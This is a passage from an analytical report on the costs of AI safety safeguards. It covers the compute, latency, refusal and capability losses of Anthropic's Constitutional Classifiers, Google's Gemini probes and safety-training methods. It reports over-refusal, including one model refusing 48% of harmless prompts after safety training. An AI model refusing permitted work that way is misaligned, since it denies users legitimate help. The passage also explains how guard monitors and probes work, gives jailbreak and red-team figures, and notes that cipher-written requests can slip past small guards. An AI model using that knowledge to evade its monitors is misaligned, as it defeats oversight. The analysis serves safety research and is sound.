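Sampling more answers helps only with tasks that the model sometimes gets right. Consider a safety method that lowers a model's score from 80% to 60%. If the model has a 60% chance of solving each problem, and the service can always recognise a correct answer, best-of-2 raises the score to 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The tax is then at most 100%. But if the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, a thousand answers per problem would still leave it at 60%. With one answer per problem, the model scores 60% in both cases, so that score isn't enough to work out the tax.

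Removed knowledge belongs to the second case. Shilov and colleagues had to retrain their model on about 92 million tokens of biology, mixed with an equal amount of other text, to match a model that had never lost the knowledge at predicting biology. That is about 5% of the size of the original training data. A user who needs the biology can't recover it by requesting more answers, and a developer who restores it for everyone gives up the protection.

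Resampling doesn't help with a request that the perplexity filter has blocked, because the filter gives the same prompt the same score every time. When the model itself refuses at random, sampling more answers can help, but it also helps attackers. If a model refuses a harmless request 20% of the time, sampling four answers and releasing any that isn't a refusal lowers this to 0.2%. If it refuses a harmful request 98% of the time, the same procedure raises the chance of a harmful answer from 2% to 7.8%. A compute figure is therefore meaningful only if the method protects as well with the extra sampling as without it.

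Extra compute can't make up for lost time either. Best-of-4 takes at least as long as writing a single answer, so it can't offset the delay a guard adds. It also can't make up for the months a developer spends on safety training before release.

Even when extra compute restores the lost ability, the amount needed depends on what people use the model for. Suppose a safety method requires no extra compute for conversation, 30% more for coding and 300% more for mathematics, and every request took the same compute before the method was applied. A general assistant whose requests are 60% conversation, 30% coding and 10% mathematics would need 39% more compute overall. A programming tool with 80% coding and 20% mathematics would need 84% more.

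## The case for measuring cost on production traffic

The gap between 39% and 84% in that example comes entirely from what people ask the model to do, which only the company running the service knows. Some developers therefore measure the cost of a safety method on production traffic, which means requests from real users of a deployed model. On this view, the costs that count are those measured in service, and a method's first reported cost is a poor guide to its eventual cost.

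Developers have supported this view mostly through practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, comes closest to arguing for it. It requires a safeguard to have reasonable overhead and latency, let users see answers as the model writes them, and block few harmless requests. It also advises other developers to include real traffic in their evaluations so that a system stays practical.

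### An overhead estimated from real conversations

Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that Anthropic trains on examples of permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes the examples using a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that define the two categories. One guard checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token, so the service can show text immediately and stop if the score gets too high.

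The first prototype was impractical to deploy because both guards were as large as the model they protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma's team then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and trained new guards from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the same weapons topics, the new system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

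A version that covered only chemical weapons cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It had an inference overhead of 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the overhead from token counts and prices. They took 1,000 prompts and answers from production traffic, which averaged 19,323 prompt tokens and 607 answer tokens. They then worked out how many tokens each guard would process and applied the prices that Anthropic charges software developers:

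overhead = price of the guards reading the prompt and answer ÷ price of the main model reading the prompt and writing the answer

The paper doesn't list the prices. Around that time, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Sonnet, and $0.80 and $4 for Haiku. At those prices, the guards cost 1.59 cents per request and the main model 6.71 cents, so the overhead is 23.8%, almost exactly the published figure. By the same formula, the prototype's two Sonnet-sized guards would have added about 89%.

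The overhead depends heavily on the traffic. For a request with a 300-token prompt and a 700-token answer, the same guards at the same prices add only 7%, because most of the bill is for writing the answer. A team that tested them on short prompts would have reported less than a third of the overhead that Anthropic found. The 2N rule misses this difference because its estimate of overhead depends only on the sizes of the models.

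Prices are an imperfect substitute for compute because they include a profit margin. If Anthropic's margin was higher on Haiku than on Sonnet, the estimate overstates the guards' share of the compute. For simplicity, the team also assumed that the second guard reads each answer once, after it is finished, but the real guard works while the main model is still writing.

### From 23.7% to about 1%

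Sharma's team presented these costs as low enough for deployment. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that the same costs had made the system less viable in deployment. Several people worked on both papers, so even one company's view of an acceptable cost can change within a year.

The old safeguard checked the prompt and the answer separately, and some attacks passed both checks. As the first step of the redesign, Cunningham's team replaced these checks with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Red-teamers, whom Anthropic pays to attack the system, then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query, but the safeguard used 50% more compute.

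The team next built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to one three times its size. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from that stage.

In the final system, a linear probe does that job. It multiplies the activations from every layer of the main model by learned weights and adds up the results. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a guard trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the guard's at 0.45.

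The table gives the published figures for the four systems. The third column is the relative compute multiplied by 23.7%, which is valid only if "last generation" means the system from the 2025 paper.

| System | Compute relative to last generation | Implied inference overhead | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
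| Exchange classifier | 150% | 35.6% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe and guard | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The 3.5% is a percentage of the old safeguard's compute, though a reader could easily mistake it for the final system's inference overhead. That overhead is about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%), consistent with the roughly 1% of added compute reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

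However, the baselines don't fully match. The 23.7% is relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same guard adds half the percentage overhead to a model twice the size. The last-generation system in the 2026 paper also protected a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and used a smaller guard for answers than the 2025 system.

The two papers also seem to count compute differently. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the exchange classifier's extra 50% to using a Haiku-sized guard on answers. But answers made up only 3% of the tokens in the 2025 estimate, so by that method a larger guard on answers could have added at most about 3% to the total. The later team must have weighted answer tokens more heavily or used traffic with much longer answers. The match between 0.8% and 1% therefore supports only the order of magnitude.

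Some of the reduction in compute had little to do with the new design. The paper credits the updated second-stage guard alone with a threefold reduction, partly because of more efficient serving. The table implies a reduction of only about 2.3-fold, from the older guard's 150 to about 64 for running the newer guard on all traffic. The 64 comes from dividing the cascade's 27.8 by 0.43, or the final system's 3.5 by 0.055. Either way, compute use fell partly because Anthropic had newer models and better software, which nobody could have predicted from the method in 2025.

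The system that used the least compute also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. If the system were no better than the last generation, red-teamers would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the test questions. The lower-compute design probably didn't weaken the protection, but we can't tell from these counts how much it strengthened it. The comparison also leaves out latency, which Sharma's team had listed as a requirement.

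### Two refusal rates for the last generation

The last-generation system appears with two refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%. Anthropic uses the higher one to report an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Starting from 0.073%, the drop is only 32%. The two rates differ in at least four ways:

- **Thresholds.** In 2025, the team let false positives rise by up to 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In 2026, it set the thresholds so that the guards refused 0.1% of WildChat.
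- **Units.** The 0.38% is a share of conversations, while the 0.073% is a share of queries. If a conversation has five queries and each has an independent 0.073% chance of refusal, about 0.36% of conversations contain one.
- **Setting.** The higher rate comes from a test on sampled conversations and is a rise over the unguarded model's rate. The lower one is the rate in the first week after deployment.
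- **Coverage.** The 2025 guards covered chemical weapons and protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later ones also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons and protected Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Either the thresholds or the units could explain the whole fivefold gap, so we can infer little from the 87% drop about how much the redesign itself reduced refusals.

The 0.38-point rise was also uncertain. It amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post announcing the paper, describes it as not statistically significant. But if the team ran both systems on the same conversations and the main model gave the same answers, the guards caused every extra refusal. Only the size of the effect would then be uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%, or 2,000 to 6,000 refusals a day on a million daily conversations.

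Production traffic is useful for measuring low refusal rates, which takes a very large sample. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 queries would contain only two or three refusals. Cunningham's team measured the final system through a month of shadow deployment, in which a safeguard checks real traffic without acting on the results. This avoids inconveniencing users, but it can't show how they would respond to a refusal, for instance by rephrasing the question and being refused again.

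Anthropic describes the resulting 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system would have refused. If some of the refused queries were harmful, the share of harmless queries refused is lower.

An average over all traffic can also hide a large effect on a small group. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate guards did. If 1% of queries are about chemistry and all the refusals fall on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means a rate of 5% for chemistry.

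Public data can roughly estimate the refusal rate in production. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier were both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries, respectively. A researcher without access to Anthropic's traffic would have overestimated both rates, but by less than a factor of three.

### Checking the probe arithmetic

Cunningham's team uses Google's open Gemma models to show how little compute a probe needs. A probe that reads L layers, each with d activations per token, does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2Ld FLOPs per token. For Gemma 3 27B, the team uses L = 46 and d = 4,096, which gives about 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with about 8 billion for a guard built on Gemma 3 4B. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) supports the second figure, since the text part of the 4B model has about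 3.9 billion parameters, which gives 7.8 billion FLOPs per token at 2 FLOPs per parameter.

The layer count and width are wrong for Gemma 3 27B. Its configuration file on Hugging Face lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the correct figure is 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000 FLOPs per token. The layer count of 46 matches the older Gemma 2 27B, but that model's configuration file, also on Hugging Face, lists a width of 4,608. The 4,096 may come from multiplying the 32 attention heads by their size of 128, which gives the same result for both models.

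The error makes little practical difference. Correcting it lowers the probe's advantage over the 4B guard from about 21,000-fold to about 12,000-fold, and the probe still adds about 0.001% to the 27B model's compute.

The probe uses so little compute that nearly all of the final system's compute goes to the exchanges it escalates. Tests on selected data can give a wrong estimate of how many exchanges that will be. On a set of weapons-related exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and guard together could stop more attacks than the guard alone while using a hundredth of the compute. In production, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, which reduced compute only 18-fold compared with running the guard on everything. The team may have chosen a more cautious threshold for production, which would explain part of the difference. But a developer who had planned from the test result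 would have set aside less than a fifth of the compute needed.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google has also put probes into its public Gemini service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main alternative was to prompt a Gemini model to classify each request, which could double the cost of the service if that model were as capable as the one it monitored.

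The next table compares some of the classifiers. The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones.

| Classifier | Overall error | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long attack prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
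| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.38% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 2.53% | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts only | 3.53% | 0.3% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 0.7% | 55.4% |

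The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than the prompted models. In these results, it does slightly worse than Flash and Pro and better than Flash Lite. The margins of error are wide, so "comparable", the word Kramár and colleagues use elsewhere, fits the evidence better than the claim in one of the paper's captions that the probes outperform language models.

#### The training cost of long inputs

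The attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of attacks in long ones, probably because it averages over the whole text and a short harmful passage has little effect on the average. Training on long prompts as well solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Long prompts were difficult to train on because their activations take up so much memory. In a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take about 10.8 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a hundred such prompts would take more than a terabyte. Google's team had to keep moving data in and out of its chips' memory during training.

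The selected probe avoids this extra compute. It takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a harmful passage counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. It missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts, although the team had trained it only on short ones.

A 22-fold increase in one-off computation matters when developers repeat that computation many times, even if it may seem small next to the computation needed to serve millions of users. The team trained each design in its main comparison 100 times from different random starting points, and AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. With the 22-fold increase, a search of that size would take as much computation as 55,000 ordinary trials. The H factor in the Green AI formula accounts for this repetition, which a developer who measures only the computation used for serving would miss.

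#### Three settings of the same cascade

Google's cascade uses the probe's score alone when it is very low or very high, and sends requests with scores in between to a prompted Gemini model. Anthropic's final system never refuses a request on the probe's score alone. Both designs let a developer choose how many requests go to the stage that uses more compute, and total compute rises almost in proportion to that number.

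Kramár's team gives several figures for the cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they don't all describe the same setting:

- At about 1/50 of the cost of running Flash on everything, the cascade already had a lower error than Flash alone. If requests are of average length, this means deferring about 2% of them.
- The setting with the lowest error defers 8% of requests, at about 1/12 of the cost of Flash.
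- An appendix gives the deferral rate for that same lowest-error setting as about 3%.

At a million requests a day, these rates would mean 20,000, 80,000 or 30,000 calls to Flash. The 8% and the 3% could both be right if 8% is the share of cost and 3% is the share of requests, with deferred requests about 2.7 times as long as average. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The lowest error and the 1/50 cost come from different settings, so a developer should not expect both together. The differences in error are also uncertain, because the margins of error overlap for most settings.

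The rate could also differ in production, because more than a third of the prompts in the listed test sets are attacks, while attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. Anthropic's 5.5% comes from a month of real requests, so it is better evidence of what a cascade costs to run, though only for Anthropic's users and its chosen threshold.

### What a cost limit would have done in 2025

If Anthropic had dropped every safeguard that added more than 5% to serving compute in 2025, it would have rejected the last-generation system (23.7%), the exchange classifier (35.6%) and the two-stage cascade (6.6%), based on the implied overheads in the table. Only the final system would have passed, and the team might never have built it. A rule that each version must add less compute than the one before would also have stopped the work, because the exchange classifier raised the overhead by half before the cascade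 lowered it.

This is one success, however, and researchers have less reason to write about methods whose overhead stayed high. Anthropic also had its own smaller models to train as guards, access to its main model's activations, and engineers to improve the serving software. An outside team with the same idea might not have reduced the overhead below 23.7%.

Whether a method's overhead can fall depends on where it comes from. The classifiers' overhead depended on the size of the guards, the share of traffic they checked and whether they could reuse the main model's computations, and Anthropic changed all three. SmoothLLM, by contrast, gets its protection from repeated queries, and faster hardware doesn't reduce their number. A developer could therefore reasonably reject SmoothLLM based on its first reported overhead while continuing to work on a guard with high overhead.

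The published 23.7% also helped the later work, which is a reason to report early costs even when they are high. When Anthropic announced the classifiers in 2025, it said it was working to reduce refusals and compute further, and the 2026 paper cites the earlier figures as the problem to solve. Anthropic could have set that target without publishing its costs, but outsiders needed the 23.7% to convert 3.5% of the old safeguard's compute into roughly 0.8% of the main model's.

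Production figures leave out the cost of developing a safeguard, such as the $95,000 that Anthropic paid in bounties when red-teamers tested the prototype. They also come from companies measuring their own products on data that outsiders can't see. If papers could report only costs measured in production, university researchers would have almost nothing to report.

Companies could narrow this gap without releasing any conversations by publishing the average lengths of prompts and answers, as Sharma and colleagues did for Claude.ai. Any research team can use those two numbers to estimate how much compute its own guard would need on similar traffic. If the compute depends mainly on the length of the text, this estimate would be much more informative than a test on short benchmark questions.

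## Whether costs measured in small experiments hold at the frontier

A university team can borrow a company's average prompt and answer lengths, but it still has to run its tests on a model it can afford, often one with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The main factual disagreement behind the four views is whether the team's figures hold for a model fifty times larger. If they don't, no reporting rule will make academic papers very useful to a frontier developer. The answer is different for compute, speed and capability.

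### Compute follows a formula

By the 2N rule, a guard with G parameters adds a fraction G ÷ N to the compute of a main model with N parameters, if both process the same tokens. The relative overhead of a guard of fixed size therefore shrinks as the main model grows. Sampling k answers instead of one adds (k − 1) × 100% to the compute for generating answers, whatever the model's size. The probe row in the table assumes the widths of Llama models of about these sizes.

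| Safeguard | 8B main model | 70B main model | 400B main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.00005% | 0.00001% | 0.000004% |
| 8B guard | 100% | 11% | 2% |
| Guard a tenth the size of the main model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two answers instead of one | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four answers instead of one | 300% | 300% | 300% |

A team that tested the 8B guard beside an 8B model would correctly report an overhead of 100%, but a developer who applied that figure to a 400B model would overestimate the overhead fiftyfold. Model size also changes how the methods compare, since the guard uses as much compute as the second answer with the 8B model but only a fiftieth as much with the 400B model.

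If a 400B mixture-of-experts model activates only 40 billion parameters per token, an 8B guard adds 20% to the compute per token, not the 2% implied by the total parameter count. The overhead also depends on how many tokens each model processes. Suppose a 70B reasoning model reads a 300-token prompt, writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and gives a 700-token answer. An 8B guard that checks only the prompt and the answer processes one eleventh as many tokens, so its overhead is about 1% instead of 11%.

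A developer can't use the formula to determine whether an 8B guard is still good enough. Anthropic cut its classifiers' overhead partly by using guards smaller than the main model, which suggests that guards don't have to grow in proportion to the model they protect. But a very capable model might follow a harmful request written in a cipher that a small guard can't read. Testing the guard with a small main model could miss this problem, because that model can't read the cipher either.

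The 6ND rule applies to both safety training and pretraining, so N cancels when the compute for one is divided by the compute for the other. The share in the first section's example, less than 0.01%, is therefore the same for a model of any size trained on the same amounts of text. However, the number of examples the model needs could change with its size.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used public data on Pythia, a family of open models, to estimate how the compute needed to defend a model grows with its size. Other researchers had trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters to recognise spam, then trained them further on attacks that fooled them. The compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to N, because every model was pretrained on the same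 300 billion tokens. As a percentage of pretraining compute, the defence therefore fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

If the trend continued, the share would be about 0.005% for a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested. But the number of attack rounds in training fell from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, which may have exaggerated the trend. Among the four smallest models, which all had 60 rounds, the exponent could be anything from −0.37 to 0.87. When training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target.

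Canale also ran a pilot with one recipe on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers barely changed with the parameter count N (an exponent of −0.05), while the compute needed to correct stated dispositions such as power-seeking grew as N^0.48. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user's opinion, the exponent was 0.89, too uncertain to distinguish from 1. An exponent below 1 means that larger models needed fewer examples, as they did for the first two corrections. But for both of these, the local exponent rose towards 1 among the larger models, so a trend fitted to small models could underestimate the compute needed at the frontier.

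### Delay depends on the machine and the traffic

FLOPs are a poor guide to speed, as Dehghani's team found for image models. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, traced much of the discrepancy to software. The CPU has to send each operation to the GPU. When the operations are small, the GPU finishes each one before the next arrives, so the total time depends on the number of operations and hardly at all on how much arithmetic each contains.

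The team timed BERT-Base, a language model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters, on a single GPU:

| Test | Arithmetic compared with the first row | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One text of 128 tokens | 1 | 13.6 ms |
| Four texts of 128 tokens at once | 4 times | 13.4 ms |
| One text of 512 tokens | at least 4 times | 13.4 ms |
| One text of 128 tokens, layers twice as wide | about 4 times | 13.4 ms |

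Reducing the arithmetic can make a model slower. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, does 42% less arithmetic than BERT and trains 33% faster. But it took longer than BERT to process new text, because the shortening steps add operations. Faster hardware doesn't always help either. When processing one text at a time, BERT ran more slowly on an A100 GPU than on the older V100, although the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high.

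A delay measured on a small model can understate or overstate the delay on a large one. A safeguard that quadrupled BERT's arithmetic without adding operations would have seemed to cause no delay, but it could make each request take four times as long on a model large enough to keep the GPU busy. A safeguard made of many tiny operations would add noticeably to BERT's running time but almost nothing to a large model's. Fernandez and colleagues found that the choice of software made little difference once the GPU processed more than 16 texts at once. FLOPs still predicted the running time poorly, because some kinds of operation take longer per FLOP than others.

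Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, tested whether a formula could correct for such effects. They repeated an older study of convolutional layers, the building blocks of many image-recognition networks, on a much newer GPU. They ran seven experiments and timed each setting 2,000 times. In one, they enlarged the layer's filter and shrank the image to keep the FLOPs constant, but the running time still rose roughly with the square of the filter's width.

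In the same experiment, the time for layers with 150 channels suddenly fell by 36%, from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds (the paper incorrectly reports about 47%). From then on, these layers ran faster than layers with 100 channels, which need less than half as many FLOPs. In another experiment, layers ran 17% to 20% faster when their number of output channels was a multiple of four.

The older study's formula adjusts FLOPs for the shape of the layer. After Barba Roque and Cruz refitted it to their GPU, its predicted times were close in one experiment but much too short in most of the others. They had to guess how the original team had fitted the formula, so the refitting may explain some of the error. Language models use different layers, and the sizes of these jumps won't carry over to them. But the results give developers little reason to expect a simple formula to convert another laboratory's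 FLOPs into milliseconds.

#### How batching and caching change a guard's overhead

Batching, or processing several requests together, adds almost no time as long as reading the model's weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. On a GPU that reads 3 terabytes per second and performs 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, a guard model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes 5.3 milliseconds to read, while its arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds per token. If the guard scores answers token by token, it can therefore process 300 answers at once in about the time it needs for one, which cuts the GPU time per token by a factor of roughly 300.

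Testing such a guard on one request at a time will greatly overstate the GPU time it would take in a busy service, which batches requests. Batching helps much less when the guard reads a finished text in one pass, because the arithmetic for 1,000 tokens already takes 16 milliseconds. Batching can also add delay. If the service collects requests for 20 milliseconds before each check, the average request waits an extra 10 milliseconds.

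Caching stores the computations for text that a model has already processed, so the model doesn't repeat them. In a ten-turn conversation that grows by 1,000 tokens per turn, a guard with a cache processes 10,000 tokens in total. A guard that reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000. If a 70B main model uses a cache, the 8B guard's overhead is 11% with a cache and 63% without one.

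A guard whose prompt begins with its own instructions can also store the computations for them and reuse the results for every request. These results take up GPU memory, which leaves less room for batching. How much a developer would gain or lose from any of this depends on how long users' conversations are, so tests on single questions can't measure it.

### Capability losses don't follow model size

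Early evidence suggested that large models lose less from alignment training than small ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of several sizes on people's preferences between answers. After this training, the small models did worse on a wide variety of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when given only a question, and about as well as before when also given worked examples.

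*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) warns in a footnote that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones. It suggests that larger models may be less likely to forget old skills when they learn something new. But it also reports that a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and that the drop didn't depend on model size.

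Results for reasoning models are much less reassuring. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One dataset had short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other had long reasoning. The table gives the changes in percentage points. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

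| Model | Safety data | Change in harmful answers | Change in GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | short refusals | −59.6 | −23.2 |
| s1.1-32B | long reasoning | −29.6 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | short refusals | −44.4 | −15.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | long reasoning | −8.6 | −1.0 |
| LIMO-32B | short refusals | −28.3 | −14.6 |
| LIMO-32B | long reasoning | +1.0 | −8.1 |

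All three models are the same size and come from the same base model, yet the loss ranges from 1 to 23 points. The training compute doesn't predict the loss either. Training s1.1-32B on the short refusals took ten minutes on eight GPUs and lowered its GPQA accuracy by more than its reasoning training had raised it. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on the long-reasoning data without becoming any safer.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss. Others treat it as a training flaw that better methods can fix. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important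 for reasoning.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, dispute the trade-off most directly. Their method trains on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, it computes a direction s in which to change the parameters for safety and a direction r for reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product s·r is negative, it removes the conflicting part of s:

s′ = s − (s·r ÷ r·r) × r

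If r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2), then s′ = (0, 2), which no longer points against r. For very small steps, the safety update then doesn't harm reasoning. Larger steps still can, and the bound Sun's team proves on the total loss grows with the square of the step size.

The team compared the method with several others on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The next table shows how the average score changed, in points, for models of three sizes.

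| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| PPO | −1.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| Alpha-align | −2.0 | −5.5 | −9.0 |

Every method did worse on the 7B model than on the 1.5B one. From 7B to 14B, four methods improved and two got worse. Alpha-align lost about 2 points on the smallest model and 9 on the largest, so a developer who had tested it only on the smallest would have underestimated the loss.

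SAVeR² had the best average at all three sizes, but some individual scores fell. The 14B model's knowledge score fell by 3.1 points, and the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. One of the five tests, AIME, has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the five-test average by 0.67 points. The 14B model answered one more AIME question correctly after training, and without that answer its average would have fallen.

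Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. If they used the full test of about 14,000 questions, that drop is too large to be due to chance. The clearest sign of a loss therefore comes from the largest model, though the team trained it on more data and for more steps than the others.

The five tests also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts. After training, the 7B version with the same safety scores as the one in the capability comparison refused 48% of harmless prompts from three over-refusal tests, up from 5%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the rate to 22%.

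Comparisons of capability loss should also be between models with the same level of safety. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that the loss grew as training raised the model's alignment score, so a method can appear to preserve capability only because its developers stopped training early. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence on these trade-offs and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

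### What "no capability loss" can mean

Many of the changes above are smaller than the tests can reliably measure. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,319), or 1.1 percentage points. The variances add when two independent runs are compared, which raises the standard error of the difference to 1.6 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3 points. A paper could therefore report no significant loss for a method that lowers accuracy by 2 points.

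Comparing the two models question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends, narrows the margin of error. The same questions are mostly difficult for both the original and the protected model, so much of the variation cancels out. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that only the questions on which the two models differ matter. If the models are equally accurate and a share f of the n answers changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(f ÷ n).

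| Answers that flip | 95% margin on 1,319 questions |
|---|---|
| 32%, as in two independent runs at 80% accuracy | 3.1 points |
| 10% | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 1.2 points |
| 1.3% | 0.6 points |

Suppose safety training turns 40 correct GSM8K answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into correct ones. The score falls by 1.5 points, well within the 3-point margin for independent runs. But if the models were equally good, each of the 60 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance of 40 or more going from correct to wrong would then be less than 1%, so the loss is probably real. Researchers can't make this comparison from two published averages because it requires the result for every question.

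Kübler and colleagues developed their test for methods that compress models, but it works equally well for safety training. When they ran an unchanged 8B Llama model twice on 25,282 questions, 1.3% of the answers flipped because of tiny rounding differences. Their compression results show that small losses carry over poorly between model sizes. Storing the attention cache at lower precision lowered accuracy by 0.79 points on the 8B model and 0.29 on a 70B one. Using 8-bit numbers for the weights and activations hurt the larger model more, lowering accuracy by 0.02 points on the 8B model and 0.61 on the 70B. The 70B tests left out one mathematics benchmark, and the 0.29-point loss was significant in only two of the three versions of the test.

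Small tests can detect only large losses. Miller calculates, under illustrative assumptions, that a test with 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points if each model answers once, or 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Huang's GPQA percentages fit a test of this size. The losses of 15 and 23 points are therefore convincing, but the 1-point loss for the DeepSeek model amounts to two questions and could easily be chance. A team would need about 3,900 questions to detect a 1-point loss equally reliably when 5% of answers flip between right and wrong.

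Finding no significant loss also doesn't show that any loss is small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes its method's effect on general capabilities as marginal, but a developer can use that claim only if it comes with a limit on how large the effect could be. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes the largest acceptable difference in advance and then tests whether the true difference lies within it. If a score falls by 0.2 points on 1,319 questions and 5% of answers flip, the true loss could be as high as 1.4 points. With 10,000 questions, it would be at most about 0.6 points, so the team could rule out a 1-point loss.

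Even a precise paired test compares only two particular models. Another training run of the same method might do more or less damage, and adding test questions can't reveal this variation. Teams need to repeat the training to measure it, as Canale did three times for most model sizes in the Qwen pilot.

### Which figures a developer can reuse

| Figure in a paper on small models | Use for a frontier model | What the developer has to supply |
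|---|---|---|
| Extra answers per request | reuse as a percentage | check that the same number still protects |
| False-alarm rate of a guard that reads only prompts | reuse for the same prompts and threshold | the mix of prompts from its own users |
| Inference overhead of a guard or probe | convert by formula | active parameters, model width, text lengths and caching |
| Compute for one safety-training run | convert with 6 × parameters × tokens | check that the same number of examples is enough |
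| Latency and throughput | measure again | its own hardware, software and batch sizes |
| Capability delta of safety training | measure again | the model it plans to release |

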